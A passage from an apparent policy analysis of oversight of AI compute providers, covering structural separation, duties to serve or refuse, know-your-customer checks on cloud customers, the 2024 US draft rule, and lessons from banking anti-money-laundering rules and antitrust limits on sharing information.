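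Two other American initiatives are less relevant here than they sound. In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records of safety incidents, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar have revived a bill to stop large online platforms from discriminating against outside services. The Miami Herald reports that they describe it as a measure to promote competition in online retail and between app providers.

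### Whether an independent cloud company would be a better monitor

Heim and colleagues warn that a provider may not check a developer's reports honestly when the two are the same company or have close financial ties. Both then gain from rapid AI development, so they have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports.

A hypothetical example shows how ownership changes a cloud provider's incentive to report honestly. Suppose an honest report would lead the government to delay a training run. The delay would reduce the developer's value by $10 billion and cost an outside provider $600 million in cloud profits.

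| Provider's relationship to the developer | Loss through ownership | Lost cloud profit | Provider's total loss from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | $10 billion | None | $10 billion |
| Provider owns 15% | $1.5 billion | $0.6 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Provider owns nothing | None | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |

If a provider that lied could expect to pay $1 billion in penalties, only the provider without a stake would be better off telling the truth. Separation would remove the largest part of the temptation to lie, but the provider would still want to keep a valuable customer. That motive could be strong for a small cloud company that earns most of its revenue from one developer.

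Renting from another large cloud may not give a developer a disinterested monitor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own part of Anthropic, for example, so none of them could monitor it disinterestedly. A provider with a stake in one developer might also be too strict with that developer's rivals, for example by treating every irregularity in their records as a violation.

The main oversight argument against separation is that a cloud company often knows more about an AI developer when the two are partners. An independent provider cannot check what data went into a model, but the FTC's findings suggest that some cloud companies already know part of this through contracts that give them access to their partners' technology and through engineers who work in both companies. An independent provider might see only the bills, power use and network traffic.

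Separation would therefore leave cloud providers knowing less about a developer's runs, but with less reason to stay silent about what they do know. The law could restore some of this knowledge by requiring developers to disclose specific facts about a run to their provider or to a government inspector. Removing a provider's financial motive while it keeps its shares would be much harder, which favours separation, provided that the disclosure rules come with it.

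Heim and colleagues do not go as far as Ramzanali. They suggest using antitrust law to limit the partnerships most likely to encourage collusion, along with whistleblower schemes, outside scrutiny and rules on independence. Providers might have to follow those rules to keep an operating licence or to buy advanced chips. These measures could start sooner than a break-up and would cover companies that build their own data centers. They would be a reasonable substitute for a break-up if inspectors could check a provider's records directly, but the case for separation would be stronger if the government had to rely on the provider's own account.

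### When a duty to serve meets a duty to refuse

Ramzanali wants non-discrimination, meaning that providers would serve everyone on reasonable terms. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could refuse computing power to developers without a required licence and pause training runs that exceed what the government has approved. These aims would conflict if a developer paid its bills but refused to test its model for dangerous abilities.

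Under current antitrust law, the provider could usually refuse. Slawson explains that American companies are generally free to choose their customers. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing*, in which the owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas withdrew from a joint ski pass with the fourth. The Supreme Court upheld a judgment against the owner because it seemed to have given up short-term profit to harm a smaller competitor.

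Later courts have kept the exception narrow. In the FTC's case against Facebook, the court asked whether the monopolist had previously dealt with the rival voluntarily and, presumably, profitably, whether it still sold the same product to similar customers, and whether it had sacrificed short-term profit to harm competition. A valid business purpose is a defence, and on the strictest reading a refusal is illegal only if hurting the rival is its only conceivable explanation. A cloud company could meet this test whether it sincerely feared that a model was unsafe or used safety as an excuse to cut off a competitor.

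Slawson proposes closing this gap with "compute neutrality" laws, meant to make suppliers act as if they cared only about the profit from selling compute. Such a supplier would have no commercial reason to turn away a paying customer whose model was dangerous, so a neutrality law would need an explicit exception for safety.

Such exceptions take several forms in American utility law. A duty to serve generally covers only reasonable requests, and a utility can normally disconnect a customer who does not pay or whose equipment endangers others. Airlines must turn away a passenger who will not consent to a security search, and they may turn away anyone they decide might endanger safety.

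Railroads have less discretion. In 2009 Union Pacific asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal railroad regulator, to excuse it from quoting rates for long-distance shipments of chlorine, a gas that can kill many people if it leaks. The railroad argued that the buyers had closer suppliers. The Board decided that Union Pacific still had to offer the service because federal safety rules already governed such shipments, and a carrier could not override those rules by deciding for itself which lawful cargo was worth the risk.

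The Wire Act of 1961 requires telephone companies to cut off illegal gambling operations after a law-enforcement agency notifies them in writing. The company must give the customer reasonable notice and is not liable for complying. The customer can ask a court or the responsible agency to restore the line.

The telephone rule fits Heim and colleagues' proposal best. A regulator would decide whether a developer lacked a licence or had exceeded its permitted compute, and every provider would have to act on that decision. A provider could then refuse the developer without breaking its duty to serve, and the developer could appeal. Heim and colleagues likewise call for formal rules on access to compute, official channels between providers and regulators, and an appeals process.

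The railroad case shows the risk of passing a neutrality law first. Congress has not created a licence for AI developers, so a company with poor safety practices may still be a lawful customer. Unless the law made an exception, a cloud company might have to serve a developer it could turn away today. Ramzanali supports publishing the grounds for refusal, which would make false excuses easier to detect but would not decide which grounds are acceptable.

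A workable neutrality law could allow providers to refuse customers who fail an identity check, lack a required licence or are subject to a government order. It would also need a rule for cases where a provider discovers an urgent danger before the regulator does. Lawmakers could permit a short suspension, with immediate notice to the regulator and a right of appeal. This would limit abuse without forcing the provider to continue a dangerous run while it waited for instructions.

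Structural separation would make it safer to give cloud providers discretion to refuse customers. A cloud company with its own AI models has a commercial reason to judge its rivals unsafe. A company that only rents out chips loses revenue when it refuses a customer and gains no advantage in AI development. Lawmakers could therefore give independent cloud companies more freedom to refuse customers, similar to what airlines have, and hold integrated companies to stricter rules.

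### Whether concentration speeds up releases

People who agree that cloud companies have too much power may still disagree about its effect on safety. In *Computational Power and AI*, a report for the AI Now Institute, which studies power in the technology industry, Vipra and Myers West claim that concentration encourages cloud companies to release products before they are ready, to protect their dominant position. The opposing worry is that more competitors would make every developer hurry.

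Economic theory offers some support for AI Now's claim. Suppose a dominant company earns $10 billion a year alone, but it and a rival would earn $3 billion each if they shared the market. The dominant company has more reason to rush, because it would lose $7 billion a year if the rival succeeded, while the rival would gain only $3 billion. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made a similar argument about patents in 1982. But a dominant company that didn't expect a rival could take its time.

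Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed the opposing worry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their mathematical model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI system, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Adding teams can increase the chance of disaster, especially when speed depends more on taking risks than on skill. The model assumes that finishing first is decisive, but companies that expect to share a market have less reason to sacrifice safety for a small lead.

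The early chatbot race fits both explanations. Google presented its chatbot Bard in February 2023, a little over two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the promotional material contained a factual error about a space telescope. Google had a lot to lose because it dominated search, but a new rival made the threat urgent. The episode cannot show whether companies would have been more careful in a market with ten similar competitors.

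Ferguson's concern suggests a third possibility, that ownership by large technology companies might slow AI development if they use their control of developers to limit competition. That would be bad for competition and possibly good for safety, although a company could also slow work on whichever of a partner's products most threaten its own business without making them any safer.

Structural separation would leave roughly as many companies developing AI, because Google's and Amazon's AI developers would still exist after a split. Those developers might have less money without the support of a profitable cloud business, and a ban on cross-ownership would cut off investment from cloud companies. Vipra and Myers West argue that companies with expensive computing infrastructure have strong incentives to keep AI development large in scale. Cloud companies would still have those incentives under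 new owners, because they would still profit from large training runs.

Non-discrimination rules and public computing capacity are more likely than separation to add developers, because they give newcomers access to chips that an incumbent might otherwise keep for itself or its partners. The fear of a more intense race is therefore a stronger objection to these remedies than to separation. Even on equal terms, however, renting the chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost roughly $188 million, which would keep most newcomers from competing at the frontier.

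## Identity checks on cloud customers

A cloud company can refuse an unlicensed developer, or warn the government about a dangerous one, only if it knows who its customer is. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that American cloud companies had no duty to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips. They proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, modelled on banks' own, for the very largest AI customers. Three months later the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on every foreign cloud customer, including people on free trials. The two schemes would affect small cloud companies very differently.

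### Who would be checked

Egan and Heim would make the duty to run identity checks depend on how much computing a customer buys. They suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, so that the duty would cover only a handful of models. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold in the 2023 executive order. Renting H100s at $2 an hour each for a training run of that size would cost about $38 million.

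The provider would convert the customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, into operations. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would finish its checks before the customer crossed the threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached it unverified. Egan and Heim expect few customers to reach the threshold unexpectedly, because those who want thousands of connected chips usually have to negotiate with a sales team in advance. They also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it.

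The count would include all of a customer's computing, but the threshold is meant for a single model. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the final training run, because developers try out many versions. A customer could therefore exceed the threshold without training a model that large. This does little harm if the only consequence is an identity check on a company that spends tens of millions of dollars.

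The check resembles the one a bank runs when a company opens an account. The customer would provide proof of incorporation, a tax number, and lists of directors and board members. It would also give the names, birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. The provider would compare these details with government registries and ask what the computing was for.

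Identity checks would cover subletting. Companies such as Microsoft rent chips from neoclouds and rent them on to others, so the company that deals with the final user would have to either check that user's identity or pass the user's name along.

Heim and colleagues built this scheme into their four roles for compute providers. For the few customers with frontier-scale orders, they suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from finance, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's owners. They also argue that American checks should cover domestic developers, who may create the same risks as foreign ones. The government's plans rely on an emergency-powers law that applies to dealings with foreigners, so they expect a domestic scheme would probably need new legislation.

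### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers and compared companies' privacy policies to find out what providers know about their customers.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, addresses, payment cards, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
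| Whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, with slower computing |
| Single machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, with slower computing |
| Contents of the work | Code, training data | No | Hidden from the provider by design |

Cloud providers know quite precisely how much computing an account has used, but they know much less reliably who is behind it. Know-your-customer (KYC) requirements are meant to help them identify customers more reliably.

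Billing records give an upper limit on what a customer could have trained. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for thirty days. If every chip ran at peak speed the whole time, the total would be about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At a more realistic 30% of peak, it would be under 10^25. The provider can therefore rule out a 10^26 FLOP run on its own chips without looking at the customer's files.

It is harder to tell whether a customer is training a new model or running a finished one for its users. A large training run tends to keep all its chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between machines and little to the outside world. Researchers trained software on records of more than 3,000 computing jobs to recognise which of ten types of AI model a job involved, and it was right 95% of the time.

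Heim and colleagues warn that the real world is messier than these tests, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs, ten of them frontier training runs, software that was wrong 5% of the time would flag nine or ten of those runs, along with about fifty other jobs. Heim and colleagues would therefore also ask customers to declare what they were doing, and have staff follow up on doubtful cases.

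The provider would still not know which data went into the model or whether the developer had tested it for dangerous abilities. Some newer chips have a sealed area in which a customer could prove one such fact without revealing anything else. According to Heim and colleagues, developers have not yet fully tested this method for large-scale training. A government can use KYC records to identify which developers to ask about safety.

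### Who is told

Under Egan and Heim's plan, most of this information would stay with the provider, which would report customers to a new unit in the Commerce Department only if they matched a "high-risk" profile. The profile might include companies on sanctions lists, companies with strong ties to a country of concern, and companies whose funding was unclear. It might also include anyone asking for far more computing than the leading models use. This last criterion would apply regardless of who owned the customer, so it could give the government early notice that a well-known developer was about to attempt something much larger.

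Heim and colleagues likewise suggest that providers could report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For customers in allied countries, the provider might report to the customer's own government, which would then share some information with the United States. This could reduce conflicts with European privacy law, but it would spread the records among more authorities.

A customer refused by one provider may go to a competitor, so Egan and Heim want providers to share information about attempts to avoid the checks. This creates a problem for competition law because a cloud company that learned how much a customer was buying elsewhere could use the information to set its own prices. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Egan and Heim ask for similar guidance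 on know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

Private set intersection is a technique that lets two companies find out which customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. It works only if both companies have recorded the customer in the same way, for example by tax number. Companies therefore need good identity checks before they can usefully share customer information.

### The US draft rule of January 2024

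The Commerce Department's proposal grew out of concern about hacking. Foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can identify them. In an executive order signed on 19 January 2021, President Trump directed the department to require identity checks on foreign customers. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined both requirements in one draft rule.

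The draft covers "infrastructure as a service", the renting of raw computing resources, and defines it broadly enough to include services that speed up websites or relay internet traffic. American providers and resellers would have five main duties:

- Collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners.
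- Keep the records for two years after an account closes or was last used.
- Make foreign resellers run the same checks, and drop within thirty days any that fail to.
- Certify each year that the identification programme is up to date, and say how often they could not verify a foreign customer.
- Report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department would define these models later, possibly by the amount of computing used.

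The government could also order providers to restrict or close the accounts of particular foreigners, or of customers from a whole country. Violations could bring civil or criminal penalties. Providers could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if they had a good programme for preventing abuse.

The draft lets providers choose how to verify a customer, as long as they can form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer is. Companies can therefore fit their checks to their customers, but some may be laxer than others. A foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company would not count as an American provider, so the duty might not cover chips that the subsidiary owned and rented out itself.

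The department had asked for comments on the identity checks in 2021, before it added the AI reports, and received 21. Many commenters supported keeping records across a broad range of services. Some doubted that the checks would work, because skilled hackers would get around them. Most wanted the department to weigh the costs against the security benefits. Others warned that the power to block accounts would drive foreign customers to providers outside the United States.

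Criticism of the duties' breadth continued. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer Other Requirements for IaaS Providers*, the law firm Fenwick compared them to regulation normally found in finance. Heim and colleagues noted complaints that checking all foreign customers would do little against cyber threats while harming privacy and making American providers less competitive. They did not assess these complaints because their proposal covered only frontier AI.

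The department's cost estimates show how little it knew about the industry it wanted to regulate. It put the number of affected companies at between 25 and 1,837. The higher figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably do not sell cloud services. Estimated total annual costs ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million, or roughly $11,000 to $93,000 per company.

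The draft's status in late 2026 is unclear, and it would bind nobody unless the department issued a final version. It lost part of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order that had instructed the department to require training reports and checks by foreign resellers. The revocation did not affect Trump's own 2021 order, so the department could still finish the basic identity checks. A separate export-control rule, in force since 19 November 2026, imposes some binding controls on remote access to advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

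### Whether only a few providers would be covered

Egan and Heim expected the burden to be low because few companies could host such large customers. They named Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia as examples of well-resourced providers with the most advanced computing. Heim and colleagues expected only limited effects on competition for the same reason. Both assessments describe the market of 2023 and early 2024, before much of the growth of neoclouds.

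The five largest owners' share of AI compute had risen to 71% by the end of 2025, so a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme that covered only them would reach more of the world's AI chips than before. But companies such as CoreWeave and SpaceX now also rent out AI chips on a large scale. The scheme would have to cover them too, because a customer could avoid the checks by using any uncovered provider with enough chips.

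The number of companies that can buy enough chips to reach the threshold depends heavily on where it is set. The chips for a ninety-day run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $1.3 billion. A run the size of GPT-4's needs about 8,700 H100s, which would cost roughly $260 million. Far more companies can raise the smaller sum, especially if they borrow against a contract with a large customer.

As chips improve, the threshold also covers more cloud providers. If a new chip is twice as fast as an H100, a company needs half as many for the same run. Egan and Heim want the government to review the threshold regularly, and they note that it might have to fall as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. A lower threshold would cover still more providers.

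The expectation that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover only large providers therefore still looks sound, since a company with $1.3 billion worth of chips is not small. It is less certain that only a few providers would be covered. The duties would also apply to young companies whose compliance departments have not kept up with their growth, so it is doubtful that every covered provider would have Microsoft's resources for checking customers.

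### What one weak provider can do

Suppose each provider has a 2% chance of failing to screen its customers, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is then about 10% for five providers and 87% for a hundred.

The expected share of computing that goes unscreened does not depend on how many equal providers there are. If each provider has a 2% chance of failing, the expected share is 5 × 2% × 20% = 2% with five providers and 100 × 2% × 1% = 2% with a hundred. Concentration makes failures rarer but larger, because when one of five providers fails, a fifth of all computing goes unscreened.

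Which of these numbers matters depends on how a customer with something to hide finds its provider.

| | 5 equal providers | 100 equal providers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of computing left unscreened | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that at least a fifth goes unscreened | 10% | Almost zero |
| Chance of getting through with one random try | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of getting through with up to twenty tries | 10% | 33% |
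| Chance of getting through if the customer knows who is weak | 10% | 87% |

With a hundred cloud providers instead of five, a government would get an equally good general picture of the industry but could find it much harder to stop one determined customer.

The difference arises because a refused customer can try another provider. If the first provider to refuse a customer could warn all the others, the customer would get only one try, and its chance of being accepted would be 2% however many providers there were. In practice, it might return under another company's name, so a warning should also identify the customer's owners. This is a strong argument for Egan and Heim's proposals to keep records of refusals and share information between providers. These measures would reduce the danger from a larger market without shrinking the market.

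If only eight of the hundred providers have enough chips for a frontier training run, the chance that at least one of those eight fails is 15%, compared with 87% for all hundred. Eight companies are also few enough to inspect closely. If inspections reduced each one's chance of failure to 0.5%, the combined risk would fall to about 4%. The 92 smaller companies could then add a lot of competition in ordinary cloud services without adding much risk from frontier training.

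A customer might try to split its work among several small providers. If it needed five of them, and each was supposed to check it, at least five providers' checks would have to fail. The chance of five or more failures among a hundred providers is only about 5%. But if each part of the work stayed below the KYC threshold, no provider would have to check the customer.

Heim and colleagues propose two ways to deter or detect developers who split a training run among providers to stay under the threshold. The first is to set the threshold only slightly above the largest existing models. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers to stay under the limit at each. The second is to have providers track how fast a customer computes as well as its total. A customer that uses 43,000 H100s for three weeks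 has done only about a quarter of a 10^26 FLOP run, but at that rate it would finish the whole run in ninety days.

The model's least realistic assumption is that every company has the same 2% chance of failure. A new company may be worse at checking customers, or need their business more. If the five largest owners, with 71% of the chips, failed 2% of the time and everyone else failed 10% of the time, the expected unscreened share would rise from 2% to about 4.3%. However, a large provider that owns part of a developer may have more reason than an independent neocloud to overlook that developer's violations.

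### Whether compliance costs would push small providers out

Fixed costs favour large companies, which can spread them over more sales. Heim and colleagues accept that new duties could keep smaller companies out of the market and strengthen the hyperscalers. Whether this would happen depends mainly on who has to comply.

A company that rents out 43,000 H100s all year at $2 an hour earns about $750 million. Even a $5 million-a-year compliance programme would take less than 1% of that. A company with 8,700 H100s would earn about $150 million, and the same programme would take over 3%, enough to matter in a business with thin profit margins. The Commerce Department's highest estimate of the average cost is $93,000 a year, which would be trivial for both companies.

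For a small reseller with $1 million in annual revenue, $93,000 would be more than 9% of that revenue. The department estimated that companies would spend an average of 274 hours learning about the rule and setting up an identification programme. Updates and certification would take another 91 hours a year. This work would be a very small burden for a hyperscaler, but at a company with five employees it would occupy one of them for about two months in the first year.

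Checking individual customers would also be a greater burden for companies that sell cheap services. The department expected each check to take twenty minutes. At an assumed labour cost of $100 an hour, that is about $33, or more than six months' revenue from a customer who rents a small server for $5 a month. Even weeks spent investigating a customer with a $188 million training run would cost the provider almost nothing by comparison. Small providers might turn away foreign customers altogether, leaving those customers with fewer companies to choose from.

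The department decided against exempting small companies because hackers could use even a small provider to attack important networks. That reasoning is sound for hacking, which may require only a few servers, but not for frontier training, which a small provider cannot host. By covering both dangers with one rule, the department would have made small companies pay for identity checks that do almost nothing to control frontier AI. Egan and Heim suggested separating the two, with light checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones only above the computing threshold.

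Shared compliance systems could reduce the burden further. The draft would let American resellers adopt their cloud provider's identification programme. Heim and colleagues suggest that a government standards agency could help make free tools available for checking how customers use compute. Either would save a small company from building everything itself, although a reseller that relied on Amazon's programme would depend more on Amazon.

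Shared systems would also make failures less independent. If a hundred providers each used a separate screening programme with an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be 87%. If they all used the same programme, that chance would drop to 2%, but a failure would affect all hundred, and a customer trying to evade the checks could use any of them. A government that encouraged small providers to share a system would therefore have to test it at least as carefully as it inspected the largest cloud companies.

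## Banking: identity checks across thousands of firms

Advocates of identity checks for cloud customers usually cite banking as their model, and American banking is far less concentrated than cloud computing. The FDIC (2026), the federal deposit insurer, counted 4,238 insured banks and savings institutions in the second quarter of 2026, and the country also has several thousand credit unions. If identity checks work in banking, they can work in an industry with many more than five companies.

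### How the American system works

Banks' identity-check duties come mostly from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. A bank must collect a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and check enough of this to form a reasonable belief about who the customer is. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify one person who controls it and anyone who owns at least 25% of it. Egan and Heim propose the same ownership threshold for cloud customers.

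Banks depend heavily on what companies tell them about their owners. Congress created a federal register of company owners in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting to it. A front company that names a false owner is therefore a problem for banks as well as cloud providers.

Banks keep monitoring an account after they open it. They report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and they generally file a *suspicious-activity report* within thirty days of noticing a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. They are not allowed to tell the customer about the suspicious-activity report. Both kinds of report go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), about 335,000 banks, casinos, money transmitters and other filers sent it 4.8 million suspicious-activity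 reports and 21.5 million cash reports that year. Calendar-year figures in Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) show that banks, savings associations and credit unions file a little over half of the suspicious-activity reports.

Federal examiners visit most banks every twelve to eighteen months and review each bank's anti-money-laundering programme. Regulators can order changes or impose fines, and the Justice Department can prosecute. All filers send their reports to one database, which 464 agencies can search directly, so an investigator does not have to ask thousands of banks for their files.

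### What the reports achieve

The best evidence that the reports are useful comes from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. In the 2025 fiscal year, 11.7% of the investigations they opened began with a report from a bank or another filer. The main subject appeared in at least one report in 88.6% of new investigations, but this is weaker evidence because two-thirds of the main subjects appeared in cash reports, which banks must file whether or not they suspect anything.

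FinCEN also surveyed people who search the database, and 91% of respondents found the information valuable, though FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. The agencies that supply these figures also rely on the reports, so they have little reason to understate the reports' value.

Other evidence is less encouraging. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, found that investigators followed up on a median of 4% of the suspicious-activity reports in its sample. Investigators may still find the other reports in later searches. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seize less than 1% of the criminal money laundered worldwide. Neither figure measures how many criminals the checks deter.

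Banking is good evidence that thousands of companies can identify customers and send a government records it can use. It is much weaker evidence that they can stop a determined offender, which a cloud rule would have to do if a single dangerous training run could cause a disaster.

### Costs for small banks

In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the costs of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at eleven banks. Compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Checking customers' identities and filing reports accounted for more than half of the cost on average. Eleven banks are too few to give a national estimate, but the higher share at the smallest banks is what one would expect from fixed costs.

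A cost of 2% can still matter to a very small bank. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis calculated in 2013 that about a third of banks with less than $50 million in assets would become unprofitable if new rules of any kind forced them to hire two more people. A bank in that position might well sell itself to a larger one that already has a compliance department.

The number of US banks was falling long before the identity checks began. The country had about 17,900 insured institutions in 1984 and 9,600 at the end of 2001, just after Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act. The number fell by about 3.6% a year in that period and by about 3.3% a year afterwards. During 2025 it fell from 4,487 to 4,336, according to FRED's *Income and Expense* (2026), a data series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

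These rates cannot isolate the effect of compliance. The earlier period included the savings and loan crisis and the end of many restrictions on banking across state lines, both of which reduced the number of banks. In 2016, Federal Reserve Board economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least three-quarters of the decline in new bank openings after the 2008 financial crisis, even without any new regulation. Compliance probably encourages some mergers among the smallest banks, but it does not appear to be the main reason the number of banks is falling.

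Hiring two more employees would cost a cloud company that hosts frontier training almost nothing by comparison. The banking evidence is more worrying for the small resellers that the Commerce Department's draft would cover.

### The failure of a very large bank

TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to neglecting its anti-money-laundering duties. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, without automatic monitoring from January 2018 to April 2024.

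Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One brought in large amounts of cash and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep processing it. Five employees helped another network by issuing dozens of ATM cards, which it used to withdraw money in Colombia.

TD Bank could easily have afforded better controls. Senior executives kept the budget for them flat while the bank's profits and risks grew, and the bank barely changed its monitoring from 2014 to 2022. Its own auditors and federal regulators repeatedly warned it about the weaknesses. The failure therefore came less from poor inspection than from how long the bank could ignore the warnings before doing so became expensive.

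Criminals also learned that the bank's controls were weak. The bank's employees called it an "easy target" in messages to each other, and prosecutors said it had become the bank of choice for several money-laundering organisations. This supports the weakest-provider model's pessimistic assumption that an offender can learn which company has poor controls. But the bank was one of the largest in the industry, so a market with fewer banks would not necessarily have kept the criminals out.

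One case cannot show whether large banks fail more often than small ones. FinCEN fined only two other companies in the same fiscal year, a cash-transport business and a California card club.

The bank agreed to pay about $1.9 billion to settle the Justice Department's case and to accept an independent monitor for three years. It kept its banking licence, but one of its regulators capped the size of its American retail banks. A cloud regulator could copy the cap by barring a negligent provider from adding AI chips. This would hurt the provider without cutting off the hospitals and shops that depend on it, so the threat would be more credible than a threat to close the provider.

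### How rival banks share information

American law gives banks two ways to combine what they know about a customer. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, an investigator gives FinCEN a suspect's name, and FinCEN asks financial institutions whether they have matching accounts or transactions. The institutions reply to FinCEN and do not see each other's replies. In the 2025 fiscal year, investigators made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organisations. FinCEN sent them to 13,887 institutions and received 64,259 matches, or about nine for each name.

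Section 314(b) lets banks share information with each other directly. A bank that wants to take part must register with FinCEN and make sure the other bank has registered too. It may use what it learns to identify and report money laundering or terrorism, or to decide whether to keep a customer, but not to compete for business. A bank that follows these rules is protected from lawsuits over the disclosure, including claims that it broke a contract or failed to tell the customer. The protection covers liability under any federal or state law, which is broad enough to include a private antitrust claim.

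Legal protection evidently allows rival institutions to share information, but participation is voluntary and most still do not take part. More than 7,200 institutions had registered in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 6,100 in FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. The number of suspicious-activity reports that mentioned such sharing rose by 36%, to about 65,500, but these were only 1.4% of all suspicious-activity reports. About 1,690 institutions filed them, almost the same number as the year before.

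### Adding up one customer's computing

Once cloud companies record a developer under the same legal identity, they still need a common unit for computing, such as H100-hours, and someone to add up the developer's use across providers.

A government office is the safest choice for this task. If a law required each provider to report its large customers to the office, the providers would not be making an agreement with each other, and none of them would see a rival's records. The office could also ask providers about a developer only when it had a reason to, as under section 314(a).

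Direct exchanges are riskier, although the Supreme Court once approved a similar one. In the 1920s, American builders could reserve all the cement for a job at a fixed price. Some reserved the full amount from several manufacturers and took the extra cement if the price rose. The manufacturers shared records of these contracts to catch such builders. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Court found this lawful because the manufacturers were protecting themselves against fraud. A developer that splits a training run among clouds to avoid a report resembles the builders who made duplicate reservations.

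In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Court reached the opposite result. Cardboard box makers had been telling each other, on request, the latest prices they had charged or quoted to particular customers. Cloud companies would therefore face much less antitrust risk if they shared quantities to detect evasion and kept prices and contract terms to themselves.

Quantities can still be commercially sensitive. Suppose a provider has sold a developer 4 × 10^25 FLOP of computing, and the office tells the provider that the developer's total has passed 10^26. The provider then knows that its rivals have sold the developer at least 6 × 10^25 FLOP, worth about $113 million at $2 per H100-hour. If only two other clouds have enough chips, the provider can probably guess which one the developer used. The office could avoid this by withholding the total from providers and contacting the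 developer directly.

In this respect concentration makes oversight harder. A bank learns little about its competitors when it hears that a customer has accounts at some of 4,000 other banks, but a hyperscaler could learn a lot from one developer's total compute use across three clouds. Until 2023 the American antitrust agencies had a rule of thumb for surveys of prices and wages in health care. They would normally not object if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed, and none accounted for more than 25% of any figure. The developer's total would not meet the last two conditions, and if it had to be three months old, it would arrive too late to stop a ninety-day training run.

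### Legal protection for sharing AI risks

The antitrust agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats, which Egan and Heim took as their model, left many companies nervous, and Congress passed a specific exemption the next year. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains that the statement was not enough because the agencies can promise not to sue but cannot stop private plaintiffs or claims under state law. In late 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

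AI developers already face this problem with *distillation*, in which one company trains a model on the answers of another company's model. Evidence about Chinese distillation campaigns is spread across several American developers. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, has testified that members were cautious in discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. The Just Security article favours a new exemption, and it comes from an organisation that advised on the bill that would create one. But Meserole's testimony describes information that cloud companies would also need to share, namely which suspicious accounts belong to the same customer.

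U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in July 2026. The bill would let companies exchange information about specified AI dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Companies could also agree to delay a model, but only if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the danger and the proposed restriction. In either case, a company would have to prove, if sued, that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The bill's protection for exchanging information would not extend to prices, costs or boycotts.

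Cloud companies could probably use this exemption to warn each other about a front company secretly training a model for the Chinese government. It is doubtful that they could use it to add up every large customer's computing, because most of those customers pose no specific danger. A law modelled on section 314(b), with registration, strict limits on use and protection from lawsuits, would suit that purpose better.

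### The lawsuit over an AI slowdown

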